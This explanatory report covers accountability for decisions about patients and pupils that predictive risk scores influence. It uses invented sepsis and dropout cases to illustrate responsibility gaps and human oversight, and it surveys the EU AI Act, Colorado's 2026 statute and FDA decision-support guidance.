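# Accountability for AI-influenced decisions about patients and students

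## What does it mean to be accountable for a decision an AI system influenced?

Hospitals, insurers, schools and universities use software to predict which patients will get worse overnight, which pupils will leave school early, and which claims or applications need a closer look. Staff then treat, refuse, promote or discipline people partly on the basis of these predictions. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify such a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator, a professional council or an appeal panel. This duty is far older than AI, and it works best when one person clearly made the decision. Predictive software divides the decision among the organisation that builds and supplies the system (the developer), the organisation that uses it on people (the deployer) and the member of staff who looks at its output (the reviewer). They sometimes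 make their parts of the decision years apart and never meet.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

A predictive score is a number that estimates how likely an event is for one person. To produce it, the developer collects old records in which the outcome is known and fits a model, a formula with adjustable weights, until its results match those outcomes as closely as possible. The deployer then runs the model on new people's records. If the scores are well calibrated, about three in ten people who score 0.3 will have the event, but their scores don't show which ones.

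Somebody picks a threshold so that staff can act on the scores. When a person's score passes it, the software produces a flag, such as an alert on a phone or a name in red on a list. The arithmetic behind a flag can be very simple. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out that a school needs no machine learning to issue a warning whenever a pupil's grade average drops below a set level.

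Lowering the threshold finds more of the patients who will deteriorate but causes more false alarms. In a made-up example, a hospital scores 1,000 patients from 0 to 100, and 20 of them are going to deteriorate. With the threshold at 60, the system flags 50 patients, 12 of whom deteriorate, so staff answer 38 false alarms and eight patients get worse with no flag. With the threshold at 50, the system flags 150 patients and finds 17 of the 20, which means five more patients found and 95 more false alarms. Hospitals can't choose the better setting from statistics alone, because it depends on how many nurses are on shift and how much harm a late response does.

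Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes real software that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it highly improbable that the software would miss a cancer and took much less precaution against false alarms, which can cause a healthy person considerable expense and distress. Matthias thinks they chose correctly, but the patients had no part in the choice.

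### Two invented cases

A 68-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery on a general ward. Every hour the hospital's software computes a deterioration score from her pulse, breathing, blood pressure and laboratory results. Overnight the score climbs from 31 to 52, still below the alert threshold of 60. A nurse notices that the woman seems drowsy, checks the screen, sees no alert and goes on with her round. By morning the woman has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She leaves intensive care two weeks later with damaged kidneys.

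A 13-year-old boy missed many weeks of school last year to look after his mother. His education authority's software puts his risk of dropping out at 0.71, above the threshold of 0.65. The school counsellor sees his name in red and passes it on. The deputy head signs a form that moves him to a lower mathematics track, where she expects him to cope better. The lower track does not lead to the examinations he would need to study engineering.

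| Choice | The patient | The pupil |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | The developer chose transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, because hospitals record it reliably | The authority's analysts chose leaving school before the final year |
| Training data | The developer used records from three large city hospitals | The analysts used ten years of grades, absences and disciplinary records, with no field for the reason for an absence |
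| Threshold | The developer proposed 60, and the hospital's safety committee accepted it to limit false alarms | The authority set 0.65 to keep the lists short enough for its counsellors |
| Purchase | The hospital board bought the system without testing it on its own patients | The authority offered it to every school, and the head teacher took it up |
| Display | The developer's designers showed alerts only, with the trend one click away | The authority's designers showed a red name and no reasons |
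| Review | Hospital managers required a medical review only after a flag, and gave the nurse twelve patients | The counsellor spent two minutes on the name and did not ring home |
| Action | The nurse did not call a doctor | The deputy head signed the move |

Transfer to intensive care depended on what doctors decided and whether a bed was free, so the hospital's model partly learned to predict which patients staff used to move, rather than which patients were ill. The boy's score predicts whether he will drop out, but the school drew its own conclusion about whether a lower track would make that more or less likely, because the score holds no information about it.

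Wisconsin schools have been in the same position. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Department of Public Instruction ran a dropout early warning system that used more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores. Such systems can still help pupils, and *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* cites experimental evidence that they can help reduce chronic absence and course failure. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), by contrast, argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, partly through the stigma of the label "dropout". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments concern what happens when schools use such systems to work on attendance and grades,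 while the criticism applies most strongly where a flag triggers an administrative step against the pupil. Even a perfectly accurate score of 0.71 would not have justified moving the boy.

### Decision support and automated decisions

Decision support is software whose output informs a decision that a person is meant to make. An automated decision takes effect without a person making it. On paper, both invented systems are decision support, because a nurse and a deputy head were meant to make the decisions.

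Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe the usual arrangement in health care. Software reads the electronic record and makes a recommendation, such as starting a diabetic patient on insulin, and the clinician either accepts it or replaces it with her own decision. They worry that this turns the clinician into a sense-check on the machine. They also note that companies have a commercial reason to position a product as decision support rather than as diagnostic, because differences in the approval processes let support products reach the market faster and more cheaply.

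The label records who is supposed to decide, but practice may differ. Suppose the deputy head moves 198 of 200 flagged pupils to a lower track. All 198 may have belonged there, or she may have stopped looking after the first dozen. To tell which, one would have to know more than the rate, including how long she spent on each form, what she could see apart from the flag, and whether she could have refused without trouble. Meaningful human review needs a reviewer with the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. Where those are missing and staff nearly always follow the output, the decision is effectively automated. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite other available evidence against it, makes this more likely.

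In the patient's case, the software did not flag her, and the hospital required a medical review only after a flag. With the made-up figures above, 950 of the 1,000 patients fall below the threshold, and none of them sees a doctor that night unless a nurse steps in unprompted. A hospital can therefore have staff carefully review every flag and still let the threshold determine most of its decisions.

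Automation is a matter of degree. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses a ten-level scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Newer medical software is moving up this scale. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, discuss AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps such as searching a patient's record, running calculations and drafting a report. They want to clearly separate recommending an action from executing it, and to require a clinician's approval for anything of high impact. Their viewpoint article doesn't test whether this separation works in practice. Even with an approval requirement, an agent that selects which records a clinician reads has shaped her decision before she approves anything.

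### Four senses of responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for an incident, they may mean different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring the outcome about. Porter and colleagues suggest that something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the patient's case, the threshold of 60, the rule that only a flag triggers a review, and the nurse's decision to carry on were together enough to delay treatment. The delay would have been avoided if the threshold had been 50, because the flag would have appeared, or if the nurse had called a doctor. The safety committee and the nurse are therefore both causally responsible, but this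 does not yet establish whether either is to blame.

Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have failed in a duty or fallen short of a reasonable standard of care for others. The nurse saw a drowsy patient and could have called someone, so she may bear some blame. The hospital board never saw the patient, but it knew that the developer had trained the model elsewhere and could have asked for a local test, so its share of the blame is arguably larger.

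*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining public accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. An actor can be accountable without having done anything wrong. The chair of the safety committee may have had good reasons for choosing 60, but she still owes them to the patient and the regulator. The deputy head has to explain the move to the boy's parents even if it turns out well, and saying "the system flagged him" does not explain it.

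Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and it can diverge from every other sense of accountability. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that someone can be vicariously responsible for harm they did not help cause, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. Someone can also be clearly to blame without being liable. The boy has lost a route to a career, but it is uncertain whether any court would order compensation for that.

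### Many hands, the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

When seven rows of choices are spread over several people and organisations, each can easily blame someone else. Scholars of government call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it to work by Thompson in 1980 and Bovens in 1998. Large bureaucracies had this problem even with paper files, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that software makes it worse, because discretion passes from the case worker who meets the citizen to IT specialists and data analysts, often at private contractors whose work outsiders seldom see. An analyst who left out a field for the reason for an absence did as much to decide the boy's case as the counsellor did, but his parents will probably never learn who she is.

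Matthias makes a stronger claim, that for some machines nobody is responsible at all. He argues that responsibility requires control, so people answer only for what they can foresee and choose. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control, and with it responsibility, to the operator by supplying a manual that explains what to expect. This transfer fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss a meeting, which proves costly. Neither the manufacturer nor anyone else could have predicted this. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with a "responsibility gap". He considers having a human expert check each output but rejects this for the lung-cancer software, because it was meant for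 places that had no expert.

Less of this applies to the patient and the pupil than it may seem, because neither invented model changes after installation and both institutions employ people who could check. An error rate is also easier to foresee than a single error. Nobody could have known beforehand that this woman would score 52 while developing sepsis. But a committee that looked at figures like the ones above would have known that the model would fail to flag eight of every twenty patients who deteriorate, and it accepted that rate when it accepted the threshold.

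Others, such as Simpson and Müller, deny that the gap matters much. In a 2016 argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, they observe that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody at fault, and that society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as is feasible and distributed it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that bridge builders have settled standards of reasonable care, while those for AI are still in dispute. Their objection seems right for the hospital, because somebody has to write a standard for judging whether a board is careless when it buys a deterioration score untested on its own wards.

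In practice, blame rarely stays unassigned for long and tends to land on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish calls that person the "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators relied on a misleading reading and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. The nurse with an alerts-only screen was in a similar position.

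Elish describes a "moral crumple zone," in which a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, but she also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer before the story broke. So operators tend to take the blame, but not always. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, and her few famous accidents can show how operators come to be blamed, but not how often.

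In medicine, the evidence is mostly about what clinicians expect. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), doctors disagreed about who would be liable for a flawed recommendation, but one psychiatrist was sure that a suicide after misplaced trust in the machine would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Clinicians in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022) feared lawsuits for failing to act on a score, or for acting too slowly. The interviews record these fears but no court rulings on them. Lawton and colleagues give a legal reason to take the fears seriously in England, where the clinician, whom they call a "liability sink", is the easiest person in the chain to sue. Her employer normally pays, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that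 a lawsuit still harms her professionally and personally, and that a developer who never pays has little reason to improve the product beyond what profit requires.

Porter and colleagues offer the most useful answer to both the gap and the crumple zone. Software is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so nobody can transfer a duty to it, and unless responsibility disappears, it must lead back to people and institutions. The table of choices supports this, since every cell contains a person or a body. Matthias's lung-cancer example does too, since by his own account the programmer decided which kind of error to prefer. Porter and colleagues also offer a test of whether an institution has asked too much of the last person in line. A duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to catch whatever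 the software misses, across twelve patients and with the trend hidden, fails at least the requirement that it be achievable.

Finding the person who made a choice does not show that she is to blame for it, because she may have had poor information or chosen sensibly. Even a full inquiry may find no one to blame for some harms. An explanation is still owed in those cases, and everyone involved in the decision can at least explain their own part.

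### Three levels of oversight

Who has to explain a decision depends on what went wrong, and it helps to separate review of a single case, oversight of the whole system, and oversight by outside bodies. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) apply a similar division to a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans.

In a single case, a radiologist compares the AI's output with the scan and overrides the output if it is wrong. She can do so only if she receives the relevant information, notices and understands it, and has the authority and time to act. Without these conditions, oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent, which Gaube and colleagues regard as the most serious failure. Adding a reviewer does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become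 unclear between two formally designated overseers. The counsellor and the deputy head could easily each assume that the other had checked.

People who oversee the whole system can look for patterns that don't show up in any single case. The nurse might have rescued the woman, but with twelve patients a night she could never have discovered that the score runs low after bowel surgery. A safety committee could discover this from a year of results. Those overseeing the system also have remedies that the nurse lacks. In the brain-scan example, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for others and reports the fault to the vendor.

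Outside bodies include regulators, inspectorates, courts and ombudsmen. Gaube and colleagues describe a compliance layer closer to the deployer, such as a hospital's own compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. The hospital does not employ an outside body, so that body can serve as the forum in Bovens's sense when the hospital itself has to answer. However, an outside body gets involved late and depends heavily on what others wrote down. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that nobody in Wisconsin systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the dropout scores. An inspector who wanted to know whether flagged pupils had received extra help, or had ended up like the boy in the invented case, would have had to ask each school.

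## What do general AI and data-protection laws require of hospitals and schools?

Most rules for doctors and teachers are specific to their sector and older than AI. Legislators have recently added general laws on software that affects people across sectors. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the developers and deployers of any system it classes as high-risk. Colorado has passed a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. Both laws do more for the pupil in the invented example than for the patient, because they leave much of medicine to the laws on medical devices and health information.

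### Two routes to high-risk status

Under the AI Act, a system can become high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) calls the first the product safety route. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and diagnostic tests. Software is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment.

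In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term no longer covers software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that arranges porters' shifts would normally be excluded. The hypothetical deterioration software is meant to prevent harm to patients, so it would probably be high-risk, provided that device law treats it as a device needing outside assessment.

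In education, Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems used for admission, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education a person may enter, and monitoring tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of each. High-risk systems include those that score university applications, grading tools whose marks count towards a final result, placement tools that recommend a beginner or an advanced class, and software that monitors exam candidates through their cameras and keystrokes. A chatbot that explains how to apply and a pronunciation tutor that has no effect on grades are not high-risk.

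Software that checks homework for plagiarism is also excluded, because the student wrote the work unsupervised and nobody was monitoring a test. The same reasoning would seem to exclude programs that estimate whether a student used AI to write an essay, even though their results can lead to a misconduct case as easily as footage from an exam camera.

Health care appears in Annex III mainly under essential services. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the list includes systems that evaluate eligibility for public health care, set health-insurance premiums or rank emergency calls. It also includes emergency-department software that puts patients in order "without performing clinical assessment". The insurance entry does not cover claims management, so a private insurer's system for deciding whether to pay a claim is not high-risk under that entry.

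Even a listed system can avoid being classed as high-risk under an exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption covers software that performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work that a person has already completed, or looks for patterns in past decisions. It does not cover any system that profiles people. A developer who relies on the exemption still has to document its reasoning before sale, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database.

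One of the European Commission's examples makes the filter look generous. Software that analyses behaviour during an online exam to detect cheating is high-risk. But if a human invigilator first notices a student looking away from the screen and then uses the software to confirm or dispel the suspicion, the Commission treats the software as improving a completed human activity and exempts it. The student faces the same accusation in both cases, and a suspicion is hardly a completed judgement. An invigilator who already suspects cheating could easily over-trust a report of unusual keystrokes. It is also hard to see why analysing a student's keystrokes and mouse movements isn't profiling.

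The Commission's examples do not include dropout scores, and their status depends on what the system is for. A score that helps schools offer support to struggling pupils does not obviously fall under any of the four educational uses. But the deputy head used the boy's score to choose his mathematics track, which is similar to what the placement tools in the examples do.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes over the developer's duties. The European Union has now specified that the original developer must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original developer owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to change the system into a high-risk one. A school could therefore take on a developer's duties without the information it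 needs to meet them, because of a single line in the terms of use.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text of the duties of deployers, which include hospitals and schools that use high-risk systems. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The oversight requirement comes close to the conditions for meaningful human review, although Article 26 does not mention time for review.

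A nurse with twelve patients could argue that "support" includes enough colleagues for her to look beyond the alerts. Her hospital might reply that the same article preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom concerns how the hospital carries out the oversight measures the developer has indicated, so it does little to justify not carrying them out. Nobody knows how many patients per nurse would be too many, and a regulator or court will have to decide.

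The duty to assign oversight would have helped in the pupil's case, where nobody had decided whether the counsellor or the deputy head should check the flag. Article 26 requires the school to choose a person, and an inspector can ask who it was and what training they had.

Article 4 sets a separate duty on staff AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent and trained.

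Deployers who control a system's input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. Under this rule, the boy's parents could object that the data has no field for the reason for an absence. They would have to direct the complaint at whoever controls that data, which in the example is the education authority more than the school.

Deployers must also monitor the system in use and keep its logs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, they must inform the developer immediately, and then the authority.

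If a year of results showed that the deterioration score runs low after bowel surgery, the hospital would surely be obliged to act. Its duty is less clear when the weakness was known from the start, as with the missed patients that the safety committee accepted when it agreed to the threshold. Article 26 gives no miss rate at which a deployer must stop using a system, so the hospital makes the first judgement on whether its own threshold is dangerous.

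Some duties depend on the kind of deployer. A public authority must check that a high-risk system is in the EU database and may not use it otherwise. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Omnibus allows them to reuse parts of the impact assessment that data-protection law already requires, and it requires the Commission's AI Office to draw up a template questionnaire. These changes will spare small schools some duplicate paperwork, but they will also make it easier to complete the form without thinking about the particular pupils.

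To find out whether a system treats some groups worse than others, a deployer often needs sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, that it is not normally allowed to use. The Omnibus does not require deployers of high-risk systems to look for bias, but it lets them process such data for this purpose when strictly necessary, under conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can also request the documentation that the Act requires. They send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the developer or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating the boy's school could use this route to get documents the school had not volunteered.

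### What patients and students can find out

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. The right to an explanation also covers only Annex III systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer to explain a decision that it took on the basis of such a system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were.

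If the boy's score counts as a placement tool, the school has to tell his parents about it and, if they ask, explain his move to a lower track. Saying only "the system flagged him" would describe the system's role but omit the main elements of the decision, such as why the deputy head thought the move would help.

If the deterioration software is high-risk only as a medical device, the AI Act gives the patient no right to notice or an explanation. Many patients will be in her position. The result is rather odd in emergency departments. Patients have both rights when software ranks them without assessing them clinically, because Annex III covers that use. Software that does assess them clinically is more likely to be a medical device, and unless Annex III also covers its use, the Act gives patients no right to be told about it. Some systems will be high-risk both as medical devices and under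 Annex III. The Omnibus settles which assessment procedure the developers of these systems follow, and a patient could argue that the Annex III listing still entitles her to notice and an explanation.

Even if the software had been listed, Article 86 might not have helped the woman with sepsis. The article covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of an AI system's output. In her case, the software raised no flag, and nobody made a decision that a hospital would normally record. She would have to persuade a court that the nurse's choice to continue her round, after checking the screen and seeing no alert, was a decision based on the software's output.

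She may do better under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general data-protection law. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR contains an equivalent one for automated decision-making. AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that this overlap and the article's restriction to high-risk systems may limit its practical effect. The GDPR right has no such restriction, so it is potentially more useful to patients than to students, who also have Article 86.

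The GDPR's rule on automated decisions is weak here because both the invented hospital and the invented school would answer that a person decided. Whether that answer is credible depends on what the person did, and the two minutes the counsellor spent on the boy's name would count against the school. The Omnibus changes little here, since the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from two provisions, one of which permits the use of sensitive data to counter bias.

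### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Developers who follow an official harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply, so without these standards they are less sure whether they do. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

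| High-risk system | Start of the deployer's duties under Articles 26 and 27 |
|---|---|
| New system under Annex III, such as an admissions or grading tool | 2 December 2027 |
| New system under Annex I, such as software in many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Model already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| Such an older model, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

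The exemption for older systems depends on when the developer first sold the model, or a deployer first put it into use, not on when a particular hospital or school bought its copy. If a developer lawfully sells a single copy of a grading tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design under the exemption for years. On the wording of the amended Article 111, a private university that bought the tool in 2031 would still have no duties under Article 26.

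This also gives developers a reason to leave an old design unchanged. A significant change triggers the full set of obligations, including a new assessment, even if it corrects a known fault. Developers often retrain predictive software on newer data, so the effect will depend heavily on whether authorities regard retraining as a significant change in design.

Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which probably applies to a state education authority's dropout score. A public hospital and a private one could have different deadlines for the same software.

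On paper, the right to an explanation under Article 86 is already in force. Before the Omnibus amended the Act, Austria's consumer-protection ministry told consumers that the article would apply from 2 August 2026 (Sozialministerium, 2025). The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a student who asks for an explanation before December 2027 is likely to hear that no system is yet high-risk in law. The university could also cite the exemption for older systems.

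Medical devices may get further relief. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the AI Act duplicates the product laws in Annex I. It can then limit particular requirements for particular systems, but only where the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well and overall protection does not fall. Either Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block its proposal.

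The Commission's power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, most of which concern the developer, but not Article 26. A hospital will therefore still have to assign competent overseers, monitor the software and suspend it when necessary. Legislators took machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act's direct requirements and ordered equivalent rules under machinery law, but they left medical devices in, at least for now.

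### Colorado's law

Colorado replaced its first AI statute before the state's attorney general had enforced it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a shift from regulating high-risk systems to requiring notice, documentation and rights for the people affected. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

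The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers consequential decisions in fields that include education, insurance and health care. It applies when an automated tool's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law still applies if a person signs the decision or a school calls its software decision support.

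The deputy head's form would probably meet both conditions, because she would not have considered moving the boy unless his name had been red. Her school might call the flag part of routine student support, which the statute excludes. But that exclusion applies only if the support does not materially influence a consequential decision, so the argument is circular. The attorney general may issue rules with examples and presumptions to settle such cases.

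Before using a covered tool on someone, the deployer must give clear notice. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link close to an application form. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has thirty days from the decision to provide three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the tool's part in it
- a simple way to ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used
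- an explanation of the person's rights to correction and human review

The deployer can withhold trade secrets, but it has to tell the person that it has done so.

The right to correction covers factual errors in personal data but not opinions, predictions or scores. The boy's parents could have a wrongly recorded absence corrected, but not the score of 0.71. Their main complaint is that the school never recorded that he was looking after his mother, which is hard to bring under the statute because the school recorded the absences themselves correctly. The parents would have to argue that the record is materially inaccurate without the reason, or raise the point at the review instead.

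Colorado law defines what makes that human review meaningful. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. In the boy's case, the reviewer would have to look at his schoolwork and the circumstances of his absences, not just reread the flag.

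This standard is more exact than the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, although neither specifies anything about time. It also applies later, since a person in Colorado gets the review on request, after an adverse outcome, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the AI Act requires competent oversight while the system is in use, whether or not anyone complains. The Colorado statute does not define "commercially reasonable", which is a strange condition to apply to a state school.

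The law's exemptions limit how far it protects patients. Most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal law on health information, or to contractors working for them. It also exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration. A health-care provider qualifies for the HIPAA exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. The law still covers decisions about a hospital's own employees.

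An exempt hospital has two duties to its patients. It must give a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which can appear with its other notices about patients' rights. If it uses a covered tool to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, it must also explain the tool's role and how to request correction and, where applicable, human review. This law would have entitled the woman with sepsis only to the general notice. Insurers already covered by a separate Colorado statute on predictive models count as compliant in their insurance business.

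Colorado's AI law does not expressly exempt public schools or universities, but it lets schools covered by FERPA, the federal law on student records, send notices and handle corrections through their existing procedures. These schools must give parents or adult students a reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration. The law defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", and a school district might argue that this doesn't include it. That argument looks weak, because the education provisions refer to a district's complaint or appeal process, which would be pointless if the law didn't cover districts.

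Enforcement may be the law's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives individuals no new right to sue. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the organisation sixty days to fix it, unless the organisation acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of a full-time post. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and complying with the new statute is no defence in those cases.

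Colorado's new AI law could take effect later than planned. x.AI, an AI developer, challenged the original statute in federal court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May 2026 that the pending case could delay the new law. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, says an executive order from President Trump challenging state AI laws has complicated matters, but it still gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot by itself repeal a state statute. For the federal government to block Colorado's law, Congress would have to override it or a court would have to strike it down.

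## When must a clinician make or sign the decision?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and Colorado's AI statute exempts most of what hospitals do for patients. Whether a clinician must make a decision herself therefore depends on medical law and, increasingly, on the state where she works. An overview on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, counts 33 state laws on AI in health care by the end of 2025. Legislators treat diagnoses, insurers' refusals of coverage, therapy and repeat prescriptions quite differently, and they have been strictest about refusals of coverage.

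### Diagnosis and treatment

Federal device law does not make doctors sign off on what software recommends. But whether the law covers the software at all depends partly on whether a doctor could check the recommendation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of device regulation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exclusion in guidance that it last revised on 29 January 2026. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software qualifies only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

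1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health-care professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
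4. It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA's guidance is not binding, but developers who ignore it risk a dispute with the agency.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language whom the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed on which patients. A doctor on a geriatric ward could then notice that the developer had tested the software mostly on people in their forties. The FDA also recommends that the output identify gaps in the patient's record, such as a missing or unexpected laboratory value. It warns against giving the doctor too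 much detail, and it accepts other approaches if they make independent review possible.

All of this concerns the product. The criterion depends on what the developer intended a doctor to be able to do, so the software does not become a device if she accepts every recommendation without reading it.

The FDA does consider how much time she has. In its view, software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also thinks that automation bias grows under time pressure and can lead people to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alert told them to act. The nurse in the invented case made the second mistake.

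Two FDA examples show roughly which predictive software the agency oversees as a medical device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, software may estimate the risk of death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant to help with planning, but software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, so that staff can intervene immediately, is a device.

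The hypothetical deterioration score predicts a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so it would almost certainly be a device. It might also fail the first criterion. The FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, but generally not vital signs that staff take at separate routine checks. An hourly score falls between the two.

The FDA thus examines software more closely where clinicians are least able to examine it themselves. That seems sensible, but once the FDA has cleared a deterioration score, device law still lets the hospital decide whether anyone reviews a patient whose score stays below the threshold.

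The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a rule that affects a whole industry, although the FDA hardly needs a citation to show that people can't review what they have no time to read. Covington, another law firm, raises the more practical problem that the FDA has never defined when a decision is time-critical.

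In its 2026 guidance, the FDA is less strict about software that gives only one answer. In 2022 it read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, which made little sense where only one treatment was right. The FDA still considers that software with a specific output fails the criterion, but it now says it will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions.

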